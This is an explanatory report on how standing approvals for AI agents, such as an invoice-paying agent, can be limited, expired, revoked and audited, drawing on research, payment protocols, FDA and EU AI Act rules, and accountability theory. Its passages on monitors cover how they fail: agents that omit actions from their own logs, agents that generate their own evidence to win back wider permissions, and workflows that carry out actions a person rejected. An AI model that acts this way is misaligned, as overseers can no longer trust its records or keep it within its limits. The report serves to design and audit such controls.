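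The Indian rules don't limit the monthly total or the number of payments. Ten payments of ₹15,000 would each be within the per-payment limit, although together they come to ₹150,000. The customer's other spending limits don't apply to these payments either, so a low daily limit on her card would not stop them. She has to rely on the notices and on the maximum she set for each payment.

Both countries' rules would have caught the £22,000 payment. A British consent for an unattended payment fixes the payee, so a payment to the new account would fail. In India, the amount alone would require a fresh authentication, but every £4,000 invoice would require one too, because even the higher Indian limit is worth much less than that. A national limit designed for phone bills and subscriptions therefore cannot replace one that a company sets from its own invoices.

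### Spending mandates for AI agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has authorised. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves that exact purchase. If she is not, she approves an "open" mandate beforehand that sets limits, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use. The agent then chooses a purchase and creates a "closed" mandate for it.

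For example, a user might allow an agent to spend up to £120 on running shoes at either of two shops. The agent finds a pair for £95 at one of them and closes the mandate for that pair, shop and price. In both cases, AP2 requires that whoever checks the mandates receives a closed one, so there is always one exact purchase to verify. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, describes limits on merchants, items and budget.

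Earlier AP2 documentation called the conditions the "Intent Mandate" and the final basket the "Cart Mandate". Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, and in version 0.2 added purchases made without the user present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The earlier documentation also listed real-time bank transfers as a future addition, so AP2 may suit card purchases better than invoices a company pays by transfer.

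An open mandate avoids the weakness Yan found, because a user who is away cannot click "yes" to a purchase outside her limits. But she also cannot correct limits that were too loose. Her signature can prove that she agreed to spend up to £120 on running shoes at either shop, but if she forgot to specify a size, the agent can buy a pair that does not fit without breaking her limits.

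## Ending an approval when time passes or something changes

The finance manager's written approval for the supplier would end on 30 June. An end date limits how long a mistake can last and makes someone review the approval, but it is only a guess about when the approval will stop making sense. If the agent's maker replaces the underlying AI model on 14 March, a model the manager never considered could make payments until the approval expires 108 days later.

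The agent's tools or task may also change before the end date, or the agent may stay the same while the world around it changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, the test results are still genuine but are weak evidence of how the agent will behave now. Shajari's proposed system would then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only make recommendations. It could restore the agent's permission once there was good evidence for doing so.

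An order may also be waiting in a queue when the limit falls. Shajari's system gives each state of the agent's permission a version number. If the agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and the limit then falls, the current version becomes 42. The software rejects the queued order, and the agent needs a new authorisation under the lower limit. This worked in tests with a simulated broker, but it depends on the change reaching the software in time.

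A human bookkeeper's authority can lapse when he should realise that circumstances have changed. Software needs someone to decide in advance which changes matter.

### A ceiling and a list of changes

Zhang and Zhang's model, published in July 2026, separates two decisions that an end date leaves open, which are whether an approval still holds after a change and how much it currently permits. The approver's list of permitted changes determines whether the approval still holds, and her ceiling, a set of effects, limits how much it permits.

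The agent does not need everything in B all the time, so the software can propose a smaller or different permission as the work goes on. If Q is the proposed permission, the active permission P is:

P = Q ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose B allows payments of up to £5,000 into the account ending 3310, and the software proposes payments of up to £8,000 into that account or the one ending 8827. The active permission then covers payments of up to £5,000 into the account ending 3310, because only those are in both sets. The agent cannot widen B, which only a new approval can replace.

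The software may reduce the active permission at any time. It may increase the permission again, within B, only if it has evidence of a kind the approver specified, such as a successful test. But an agent can often produce such evidence itself, for example by running its own tests. Zhang and Zhang therefore advise treating that evidence as a guide to reliability and assuming the agent might obtain everything in B. An approver who wants stronger protection for the most dangerous permissions can make them depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent test or a person's signature.

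Permissions also tend to grow and stay large because evidence from earlier successes never expires. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps.

The list of changes works independently of the ceiling. An unlisted change suspends the approval even if the next action lies within B.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that can make an approval out of date. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent.

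| What changes | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The maker replaces the model | Test the agent again and continue only if the list includes this change |
| Tools and access | The agent gains a tool that edits suppliers' bank details | Work out what the agent can now do, then narrow its permission or ask for a new approval |
| Delegation | The agent passes some invoices to a subagent | Give the subagent only the permission it needs for those invoices |
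| The stage of the task | The agent moves from preparing payments to sending them | Use a separate permission for each stage |
| The information the agent trusts | The agent saves text from a supplier's email as a lasting instruction | Record where the text came from and review it before any serious action |
| The safeguards | Someone turns off the check against purchase orders | Stop until a person outside the agent's control approves the change |

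These kinds of change can overlap. For example, an email that becomes a lasting instruction also changes the agent's memory. A new stage of the task is the easiest change to miss, because software that checks only for changes to the agent would not detect it.

### A model upgrade in the invoice example

Suppose the manager's list allows the agent to save notes about past invoices but does not mention new models. An invoice for £4,100 arrives on 15 March, the day after the upgrade. It matches an order, the goods have been delivered, and the account is the usual one. The payment is within B, but the software suspends the approval because the model has changed, and the invoice waits for the manager.

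The suspension gives the manager a chance to test the new model before it pays anything. The limits still apply, but they mainly control the size and destination of payments. The old model may have been good at detecting when the supplier billed twice for one delivery under different order numbers, and the new one may not be. Such mistakes could cost up to the ceiling of £20,000 a month without breaking a limit.

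If her list had included new versions from the same maker, the £4,100 payment would have gone through. A switch to another company's model would still have suspended the approval. Either way, the software has to detect that the model has changed. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a company supplying a model over the internet may change it without telling users.

### What the proof depends on

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot take its effects beyond the ceilings that users approved. Their argument is that an action's real effects are within its requested effects, which are within the active permission, which is within B. This holds under four assumptions:

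- Every effect that needs protection, such as a payment, passes through a separate program called a monitor.
- An action never does more than the monitor believes it will do.
- Every active permission, including any that the agent passes to a subagent, stays within a ceiling that a user approved.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The second assumption is particularly hard to guarantee. Suppose an agent may run tests on a program but may not send data over the internet. An update adds a tool that sends the test results to an outside server, but the monitor's description of the agent doesn't include the change. The monitor applies its rules correctly to this outdated description and allows the test, so data leaves the company every time the agent runs one.

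Even if all four assumptions hold, the proof covers only individual effects, so it does not rule out a case like the auditor's report, where permitted steps combined to produce a forbidden result.

Adding a software package and editing a setting may each be on the approver's list, but together they may open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call such combinations the main open problem in their model. They have no measurements of how often changes make real approvals unsafe, so designers can use the model as a guide but not to predict how much harm a design would prevent.

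### Permissions that end with part of a task

An approval can also end when the work that justified it is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this idea in PORTICO, a program that controls what a coding agent can do at each point in a task.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to add a timeout setting to one file and make the matching change in a second. At first the agent can use only the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the task's rules and issues a temporary handle, which works only for that file and that part of the task. PORTICO cancels the handle when the tests pass. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open or edit the file again without a new handle. The agent can't change the permission by saying that part of the task is finished, because PORTICO relies only on events from trusted software or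 a person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the second file again, PORTICO blocked it every time, and the other version allowed it every time. In six other cases, a script tried to change a file using an old handle. PORTICO stopped all six, and the other version stopped none.

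These results show that the mechanism works, although a system that never withdraws permissions was bound to accept old ones. They don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work. On 14 tasks in real software projects, every version finished without a forbidden action, including one that gave the agent full access throughout.

The drawback of closing permissions is clearer. In 42 additional runs on real projects, PORTICO finished 31 tasks, while the version that kept permissions open finished all 42. Some permissions closed too early, some rules gave the agent no way to reopen them, and sometimes the agent did not ask. An unfinished task is at least easier to notice than a leftover permission, which may go undetected until the agent misuses it.

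Temporary permissions still let the agent do much more work than a fixed, narrow set. In 185 runs on tasks that mostly needed access beyond the starting files, the agent completed 87% with PORTICO and 21% when it could not get more access. With a broader fixed list of allowed tools and files, it completed 97%, but some of those runs went outside the task's limits.

### Withdrawing an approval while work is running

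PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time. If an action is already under way when its permission ends, the software has to check the permission again just before the action takes effect. This check is much harder once the work has left the agent's own computer.

Suppose the supplier warns the finance manager about fake invoices, and she withdraws her approval at 2 pm. The agent has already passed three invoices to a subagent and scheduled a bank payment for 5 pm. She stops the agent and sees a message confirming the cancellation, but the bank may still send the payment.

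Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful shutdown are not enough. A cancellation message may mean only that a service has received the request. Closing a program does not stop tasks it gave to other programs. Cancelling the agent's login may not affect a payment the bank has already accepted, or a second login the agent created with the first.

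The method first retires the approval in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Then every system that can carry out an action installs a "fence", a check that rejects anything arriving under the retired approval. In the invoice case, the bank would need a fence that covered the payment in its queue.

Installing the fences takes time. If the manager withdraws her approval at 2 pm and the bank installs its fence at 2.05, the bank may still accept a payment at 2.03. That payment stands, but the bank must report it so that the final record is complete.

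The method classifies a shutdown as complete, incomplete, or undetermined. It is complete if the software can account for all the work under the old approval and every fence is in place. It is incomplete if the software detects that something is still open. If the bank doesn't reply, the result is undetermined, however long the manager waits.

Some work may have more than one approval. For example, the purchasing department may have separately approved the subagent's work on the same three invoices. Closing the subagent would stop work the department still wants, but leaving it running could let it keep using the manager's withdrawn approval. Zhu and Wang let the work continue only after the software confirms that the department's approval is current and sufficient by itself. If the payments need both approvals, they stop when either one ends.

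Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 cases. An already scheduled action still went through in the two cases that relied on cancellation alone, and in one where the software retired the approval but installed no fence. When the software did both, it rejected the late action in all four cases, including one after a restart and one in which another program had an outdated record. A separate checking program gave the same result in all 17 cases.

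All of this ran on a local test system, with no real bank or other outside service. If a service can't install a fence or report on unfinished work, the result would be undetermined. The method also can't reverse a payment the bank has already accepted. Before connecting an agent to a bank, a company should therefore find out whether it can cancel a queued payment, and until what point. A shorter queue would also leave less work to recall.

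### The cost of asking again

An approval that ends after every change would be useless. Suppose the invoice agent saves a note after each payment, and the software suspends the approval whenever a note is added. The manager would have to approve every payment separately, which the standing approval was meant to avoid. She might also start approving without reading, as many of Anthropic's testers did after repeated prompts.

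Zhang and Zhang reject both the view that any change ends an approval and the view that an approval survives every change. The approver has to judge which changes could affect the actions she cares about. For example, a note telling the agent to accept future invoices without an order matters, but a note recording that an invoice arrived on Tuesday probably doesn't.

After a minor update, the software could also restrict the approval instead of suspending it, letting the agent prepare payments but not send them. The manager could then review a week's payments together and decide whether to restore the full permission. This would delay some payments, but she would judge the new version on real work instead of answering a prompt about a version number.

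A request for re-approval should describe what has changed. If the manager is asked only "Renew permission for this supplier?", she may simply renew her old decision, as the reviewers at Minab did when they kept the school on the target list. She also needs to know that the model is new, how it did in tests, and how much the agent has paid since she last looked.

Zhang and Zhang suggest four measurements for finding the right balance:

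- how often an approval survives a change
- how often the agent then does something the original approval did not allow
- how often a harmless change suspends an approval
- how often people have to approve again

They have not collected these figures, but an organisation could collect them for its own agents. If a manager renews an approval 50 times out of 50, the list of permitted changes may be too short, or she may have stopped reading. Checking a sample of the renewals would help show which.

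### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators have a similar problem with AI products that their makers keep improving. In the United States, many medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale, and a significant change can require another application. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some of those changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make them without a separate authorisation for each one, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

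The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a December 2024 version. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

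Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might describe retraining the software on images from newer scanners. The method could require the company to test each new version on 2,000 scans not used for training, and to release it only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes. The impact assessment would cover the possible harm, such as more false alarms on older scanners, and how the company would control it.

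The FDA's officials would not see the retrained version before its release, but they would have approved the kind of change, the test and the pass mark. If a new version found only 93% of the strokes, the company could not release it under the plan.

The plan also wouldn't let the company add a feature that looks for tumours, because that would give the software a new purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding. The approval therefore has a list of permitted changes and an outer limit, much like the model Zhang and Zhang propose for AI agents.

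### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system (full text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*).

The Act separately defines which modifications are substantial. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or change the purpose for which the system was assessed. CERRE is a think tank, and its project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

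Article 43(4) adds a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change in such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider decided on it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, the original assessment must also have covered the change. The recital gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

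CERRE describes a shop that buys a system for ranking job applicants and later uses it to choose employees for promotion. The shop also gives the system attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they would probably count as a substantial modification. The shop would then legally become the system's provider and would itself have to get a new assessment.

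Smaller changes are harder to classify. The shop might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the score an applicant needs. The vendor might replace the underlying AI model, making the predictions noticeably more or less accurate. According to CERRE, whether the new model is a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. So the same upgrade could need a new assessment at one company but not at another.

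The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the Act in July 2026, but it replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43. According to CERRE, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system. Organisations therefore have little experience of how regulators will treat planned changes.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 27(2) lets them rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the system's provider. They must update the assessment if they consider that something in it has changed or is out of date.

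For example, a city might assess a system that helps decide housing applications in one district, then rely on that assessment when it introduces the system in another. This would be reasonable if the two districts had similar applicants and staff, and the staff used the system in much the same way. It would be harder to defend if many applicants in the second district spoke another language and the system often misread their forms. The weakness of Article 27(2) is that it relies on the city to notice the difference, even though admitting it would create more work for the city.

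### Whether to approve changes before they exist

Approving changes in advance can make safety checks both better and faster. A company that must set its pass mark before training a new version can't lower it after seeing a disappointing result. Patients can get a more accurate device sooner, and the regulator can spend its time on changes that nobody planned. The company also has less reason to keep selling an outdated version to avoid another application.

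But the regulator has to judge a version that doesn't exist yet, so its judgment depends on how well the plan describes that version. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the original assessment. A provider that lists "improvements to the model" may avoid more new assessments than one that lists "retraining on the same kind of data", although the broader wording gives the regulator much less to check.

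A plan can also allow small changes to add up. If each new version may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could reduce a system's accuracy from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original, or setting a minimum accuracy that no update can lower, would prevent this.

A change that improves one system may harm another. In a hypothetical hospital that CERRE describes, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean. The second system may then give worse warnings, although nobody has changed it. Even if each system had a valid approval, the hospital would still need someone to test them together.

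A change that was not approved in advance may need only a partial review. CERRE notes that under general EU guidance on product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on parts of a product that a change does not affect. This weakens the case for approving very broad plans in advance, because a company can get approval for an unexpected change without repeating the whole review.

The finance manager could write a small change plan for the invoice agent, covering new versions of the model from the same maker. Before a new version paid anything, a colleague would test it on 200 old invoices, including 20 that billed for a delivery the company had already paid for. The approval would continue until 30 June only if the new version caught all 20 and made no more than two mistakes on the rest. A version that caught all 20 could still miss as many as one in seven duplicates in later use,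 so the payment software should also check for them.

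## Tracing a decision to an approval and naming who answers

Testing a new version of the invoice agent reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them, and someone will eventually dispute a payment. An auditor must then find out which approval the payment relied on and whether that approval covered it. The company must also decide who has to explain the payment and correct any error, which is separate from who is legally liable for the money.

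*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what an auditor needs to establish about an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Many organisations would struggle to say who was responsible. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems, though the survey may not be representative. They also explain how the link gets lost. When one agent passes work to another, each may identify itself correctly but drop or summarise the task and limits that a person approved.

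### What the record must hold

An auditor needs a record of the approval and a record of each later decision that relied on it. In the invoice case, the "always allow" click left large gaps in both.

| What to record | What the company has after the click |
|---|---|
| **The approval** | |
| Who approved, in what role, and how much she may approve | Her name |
| What the prompt showed her | Nothing |
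| Her answer, and any change she made to the proposal | "Always allow" |
| The scope | The supplier's name |
| The versions of the model, the tools and the rule | Nothing |
| The end date, and any changes that end the approval sooner | Nothing |
| **Each later decision** | |
| Which approval it relied on | The permission rule that matched |
| The exact action, the time and the versions in use | The amount, account and time, but no versions |

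Most of the approval fields appear in *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents that work with spatial data. Its record includes the evidence the approver viewed and the version of the plan she authorised. The evidence is especially useful in a dispute because it shows what she had a chance to notice. The software should save the prompt exactly as it appeared, because a prompt rebuilt later from the supplier's current details would show the auditor the new bank account instead of the one the manager saw.

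Old versions of the permission rule matter for a similar reason. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a reviewer should be able to tell, without looking up current permissions, whether each action was authorised when it happened. If the manager adds a £5,000 limit in November, an auditor who checks the current settings in December might think the agent broke it in October.

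*Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, stores each action's fingerprint with the decision that allowed it. If the decision relied on a standing approval, the software would also have to store that approval's reference number. Otherwise, an auditor could see that the software allowed a payment but not whose approval it relied on.

The record should also include refused actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The system checks every action against these limits and logs the attempts it blocks. If the log shows ten blocked transfers in a month, the company can investigate whether the limit is too low or the agent is making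 mistakes.

### Who writes the record

Suppose a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim until the firm specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will reach a verdict.

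In Zhao's invented example, the policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends an email. The agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation for one email, and the firm's mail gateway shows that the email went out. But the separate server that issues grants has no record of one for that email. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim for the whole month. If part of the log is missing, the auditor can't decide and should say which record would have settled it.

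Proving the claim takes much more, because the auditor has to match every email to a grant and needs an email list that the agent did not write. If an agent leaves an email out of its own log, the log looks the same as if the email had never existed. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they protect only the entries that someone made. Zhao cites a test in which a chain of fingerprints over the agent software's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

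For payments, the outside record is the bank statement. An auditor should start there and work back to the approvals, because an audit that starts from the agent's log would miss any payment the agent failed to record.

The auditor should also trace each approval forward to what the software did, since the software may not have followed the recorded answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 publicly available workflows for n8n, an automation tool. After a person chose "reject", 55 stopped the action and four carried it out. One of the four followed its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 is only a rough guide to how common the fault is.

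Approved actions can also go uncompleted. In separate tests of three AI models, Deng and colleagues found that none of 300 refused actions went ahead, but seven of 300 approved ones remained unfinished. One software framework for running agents recorded approvals correctly but dropped half of the approved actions after a pause. A company that used the approvals in that log to count its payments would overestimate how many it had made.

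Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. As Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so organisations have to work that out themselves.

### Six questions for a disputed payment

After finding the approval, the auditor can compare it with the disputed decision. Suppose the finance manager clicked "always allow" on 12 January, the agent's maker replaced the AI model on 14 March, and the £22,000 payment went out on 9 October, although nobody at the company had confirmed the new bank details.

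| Question | At the approval | At the payment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same kind of action? | Paying an invoice | Paying an invoice | Yes |
| Is it the same object? | The supplier's account ending 3310 | An account ending 8827 | No |
| Is it within the limits? | None recorded | £22,000 | Not recorded |
| Is the approval still in time? | No end date | 270 days later | Not recorded |
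| Is it the same system? | The January model | The model installed on 14 March | No |
| Are the relevant facts the same? | Bank details the company had on file | Changed details that nobody had confirmed | No |

The approval covers the payment only if every answer is yes. A "no" rules this out unless the approver allowed for that change in advance, such as by permitting new versions of the same model. "Not recorded" should never count as a yes. It leaves the matter undecided, and it is a fault in the record even if the payment turns out to be fine.

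For the £22,000 payment, the answer to only one of the questions is yes, so the manager's approval did not cover it, even though it matched the permission rule. The company therefore can't defend the payment by pointing to her approval. The payment could still have been correct, since the supplier may really have changed banks.

The ordinary payments also need checking. Those made before 14 March used the same account and model, but because the approval's limit and end date are missing, it is unclear whether it covers them. It does not cover those made afterwards, because they used the new model. The company has no reason to reverse any of these payments if the invoices were genuine, but it should not describe them as approved by the manager.

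Relevant facts are the hardest part of the comparison because they may not be part of the action. In another of Deng and colleagues' tests, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that the account kept a certain reserve. A different authorised payment then reduced the reserve. The agent's software still made the transfer all four times it was tested with each of the three models. The amount and recipient had not changed, so an auditor would find the error only if the record included the condition.

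A complete record can show what appeared on the manager's screen and what she clicked, but not what she understood. To learn that, someone has to ask her, preferably soon after she approves.

### What a clean sample proves

An organisation that makes 12,000 automated decisions a year can't investigate each one by hand. Suppose an auditor picks 300 at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

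(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

One per cent of 12,000 is 120, so the organisation could still have made about 120 wrong decisions. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean cases is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Decisions checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions in 12,000 |
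|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | about 3% | about 360 |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% | about 120 |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% | about 190 |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% | about 12 |

A sample check also can't identify wrong decisions outside the sample, which was the weakness of the one reportedly done on Lavender's target lists.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error she looks at. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to finding the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the plausible rate doubles to 2%, or 240 wrong decisions. If she notices 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the rate rises to about 7%, or nearly 900 wrong decisions.

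The result holds only while new cases resemble the sample. A clean sample from February is weak evidence about the decisions of a model installed in March, so the organisation needs a new sample after such a change. A random sample can also miss rare cases. If 40 of the 12,000 decisions are payments to new bank accounts, a random sample of 300 will include one of them on average and has a 36% chance of including none. It is better to check all 40 and sample the rest.

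In the invoice case, a reviewer who checked ten of the 40 unreviewed payments at random would have had a one in four chance of picking the £22,000 payment. Sorting the payments by account number would have revealed it immediately.

### Measures to watch

Software can calculate some warning signs for every decision, without a sample:

- **Decisions per review** is the number of decisions that relied on an approval for each time a person reviewed the results. The manager's approval had reached 40 by 9 October. A high number may be reasonable for small, reversible actions, but a sudden rise deserves an explanation.
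- **Age of the approval relied on** is the time between the approval and the decision, which was 270 days for the last payment. An organisation should report the oldest as well as the average, because hundreds of recent approvals can hide one from years ago.
- **Share of decisions with no traceable approval** should be close to zero. If 240 of 12,000 decisions have no link to an approval, the share is 2%, and the organisation can look up all 240.

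The invoice agent would score perfectly on traceability, so the six questions are still necessary to establish whether an approval covered the decision.

Where people review individual actions, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long each review takes. Very few rejections or very short reviews may mean that people have stopped paying attention. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says an approval rate of 99% probably means reviewers are rubber-stamping.

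But a good agent would also produce a high approval rate, and reviewers can meet a target for rejections by refusing harmless actions. A better test is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and measure how many the reviewers catch. That figure would also show how far to trust a sample in which they found no errors. The planted cases must be harmless if someone approves them. For example, approving a test invoice should not lead to a real payment.

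### The person who said yes

The approver is the obvious person to ask for an explanation. The finance manager chose "always allow" when she could have approved just one payment, and she could have withdrawn the permission at any time.

An approver can be responsible for a payment she never saw. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who causes an accident. The driver may have been unable to control the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice.

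The main objection is that the driver knew what alcohol does, while the manager probably did not know that her permission rule contained no bank account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that tracing succeeds only if at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

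Blaming the approver can also protect everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person blamed in this way to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought the system had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

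Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes worsened the accident, but she objects to an explanation that stops with them. Likewise, the finance manager should have to explain why she clicked "always allow" for a supplier, but if the inquiry stopped there, her colleagues would still be offered the same button.

### The people who wrote the rule

In the invoice case, the manager clicked the button, but designers at the agent's maker decided that the click would store only a name. A good argument for asking the designers to answer for the result is that whoever writes a rule can test it on many cases before anyone uses it, and correcting it prevents the same mistake for everyone.

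However, a rule's author may not control how others use it. Suppose a library committee writes its rule about overdue books for a branch with four-week loans, and another branch copies it for one-week loans. The committee can explain why it set the number at three books, but the second branch has to explain why it thought the rule would suit its readers.

Tracing can also fail when the author and the user each meet only part of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition.

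The same could happen with the invoice agent. Its designers know that the rule ignores bank accounts, but they assume that customers will check them. The manager, who knows that she is responsible for payments, assumes that the software checks the accounts. A prompt reading "This will allow payments of any amount to any account" would show her that it doesn't.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. The manager bears more of the responsibility if she could have read the whole rule in plain words before clicking, and the designers bear more if she would have needed to open a settings file written in code.

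The tracing condition has weaknesses as a practical test. A company could train one employee, give her a title and claim to have met it. In a large system, perhaps no single person understands all the important effects. The condition also comes from a debate about weapons, and it is a requirement for human control that does not determine how to divide blame. For a supplier payment, it is most useful before the agent starts work, for identifying who at the company knows what the approval will allow and checking whether that person expects to answer for it.

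### The organisation and its supplier

IMDA says the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for its actions. The organisation decides what the agent may do, how many people supervise it and how much time they have. It can also compensate someone or correct a decision long after the approver has left.

Holding "the organisation" responsible can leave no particular person responsible. The company might apologise and refund the money without anyone having to change the rule. IMDA therefore suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses and limits; product teams build, test and monitor the agent; security teams protect it; and users follow the usage policies and report problems. The framework's example from PwC Singapore adds a "use case owner", who is accountable for responsible use of a report-writing system and for making sure people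 oversee it properly.

Donna Wilczek of the invoicing software company Basware says in ITPro's article that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, the executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for its design, and an employee who reviews an exception is responsible only for the decision they can actually make. The process owner needs the power to change or suspend the process, or they will become another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

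IMDA's framework is a best-practice guide first published on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework's case studies describe how companies say they divide responsibility, but they don't show whether the division works when something goes wrong.

There is a strong case for the supplier sharing responsibility for faults every customer would encounter. The supplier knows how the "always allow" button works, chose the default settings and can correct them for all customers at once. But it can't know that a particular vendor has changed banks, and it didn't decide to let the agent pay invoices. A customer who ignores a clear warning can't reasonably expect the supplier to answer for the result.

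Both sides need to agree on this division before anything goes wrong. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, warns that unclear boundaries between suppliers and customers delay the response to incidents. IMDA advises organisations to set out each side's obligations in the contract and to ask suppliers for features such as logs of the agent's actions. If a supplier can't provide them, the organisation should find another solution or give the agent less to do.

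### Answering for a rule and for a single case

Someone who reviews a case answers for her judgement of the facts in front of her. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan application because she misunderstands the applicant's income. She has to explain how she read the file, and the bank can correct the mistake by reviewing the file again. If the figures were confusing and she took reasonable care, she may not deserve blame.

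Someone who approves a rule for 12,000 applications has to answer different questions. Before anyone applies, she can expect some of the decisions to be wrong. If the error rate is 1%, about 120 will be wrong, and she needs to explain why she considered that acceptable, whether the errors would fall mainly on one group, and how the people affected could get them corrected. Individual reviewers' errors may be scattered, but all 120 of the rule's errors could affect applicants who are paid in a foreign currency.

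A reviewer may finish with a case when she signs it, but a rule keeps producing decisions, so its author or owner also has to keep watching the results. When one decision proves wrong, she must find out whether the rule caused it and, if so, search for everyone else the rule affected. Meta's appeals process failed to do this when it restored individual posts but left the Colombian cartoon in the image bank.

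A single wrong result does not prove that the rule's author was careless. A rule that makes 120 mistakes may still be better than reviewers who would have made 300. It would be unfair to treat her as though she had read all 120 files and ignored the mistakes, but not having read them does not excuse her.

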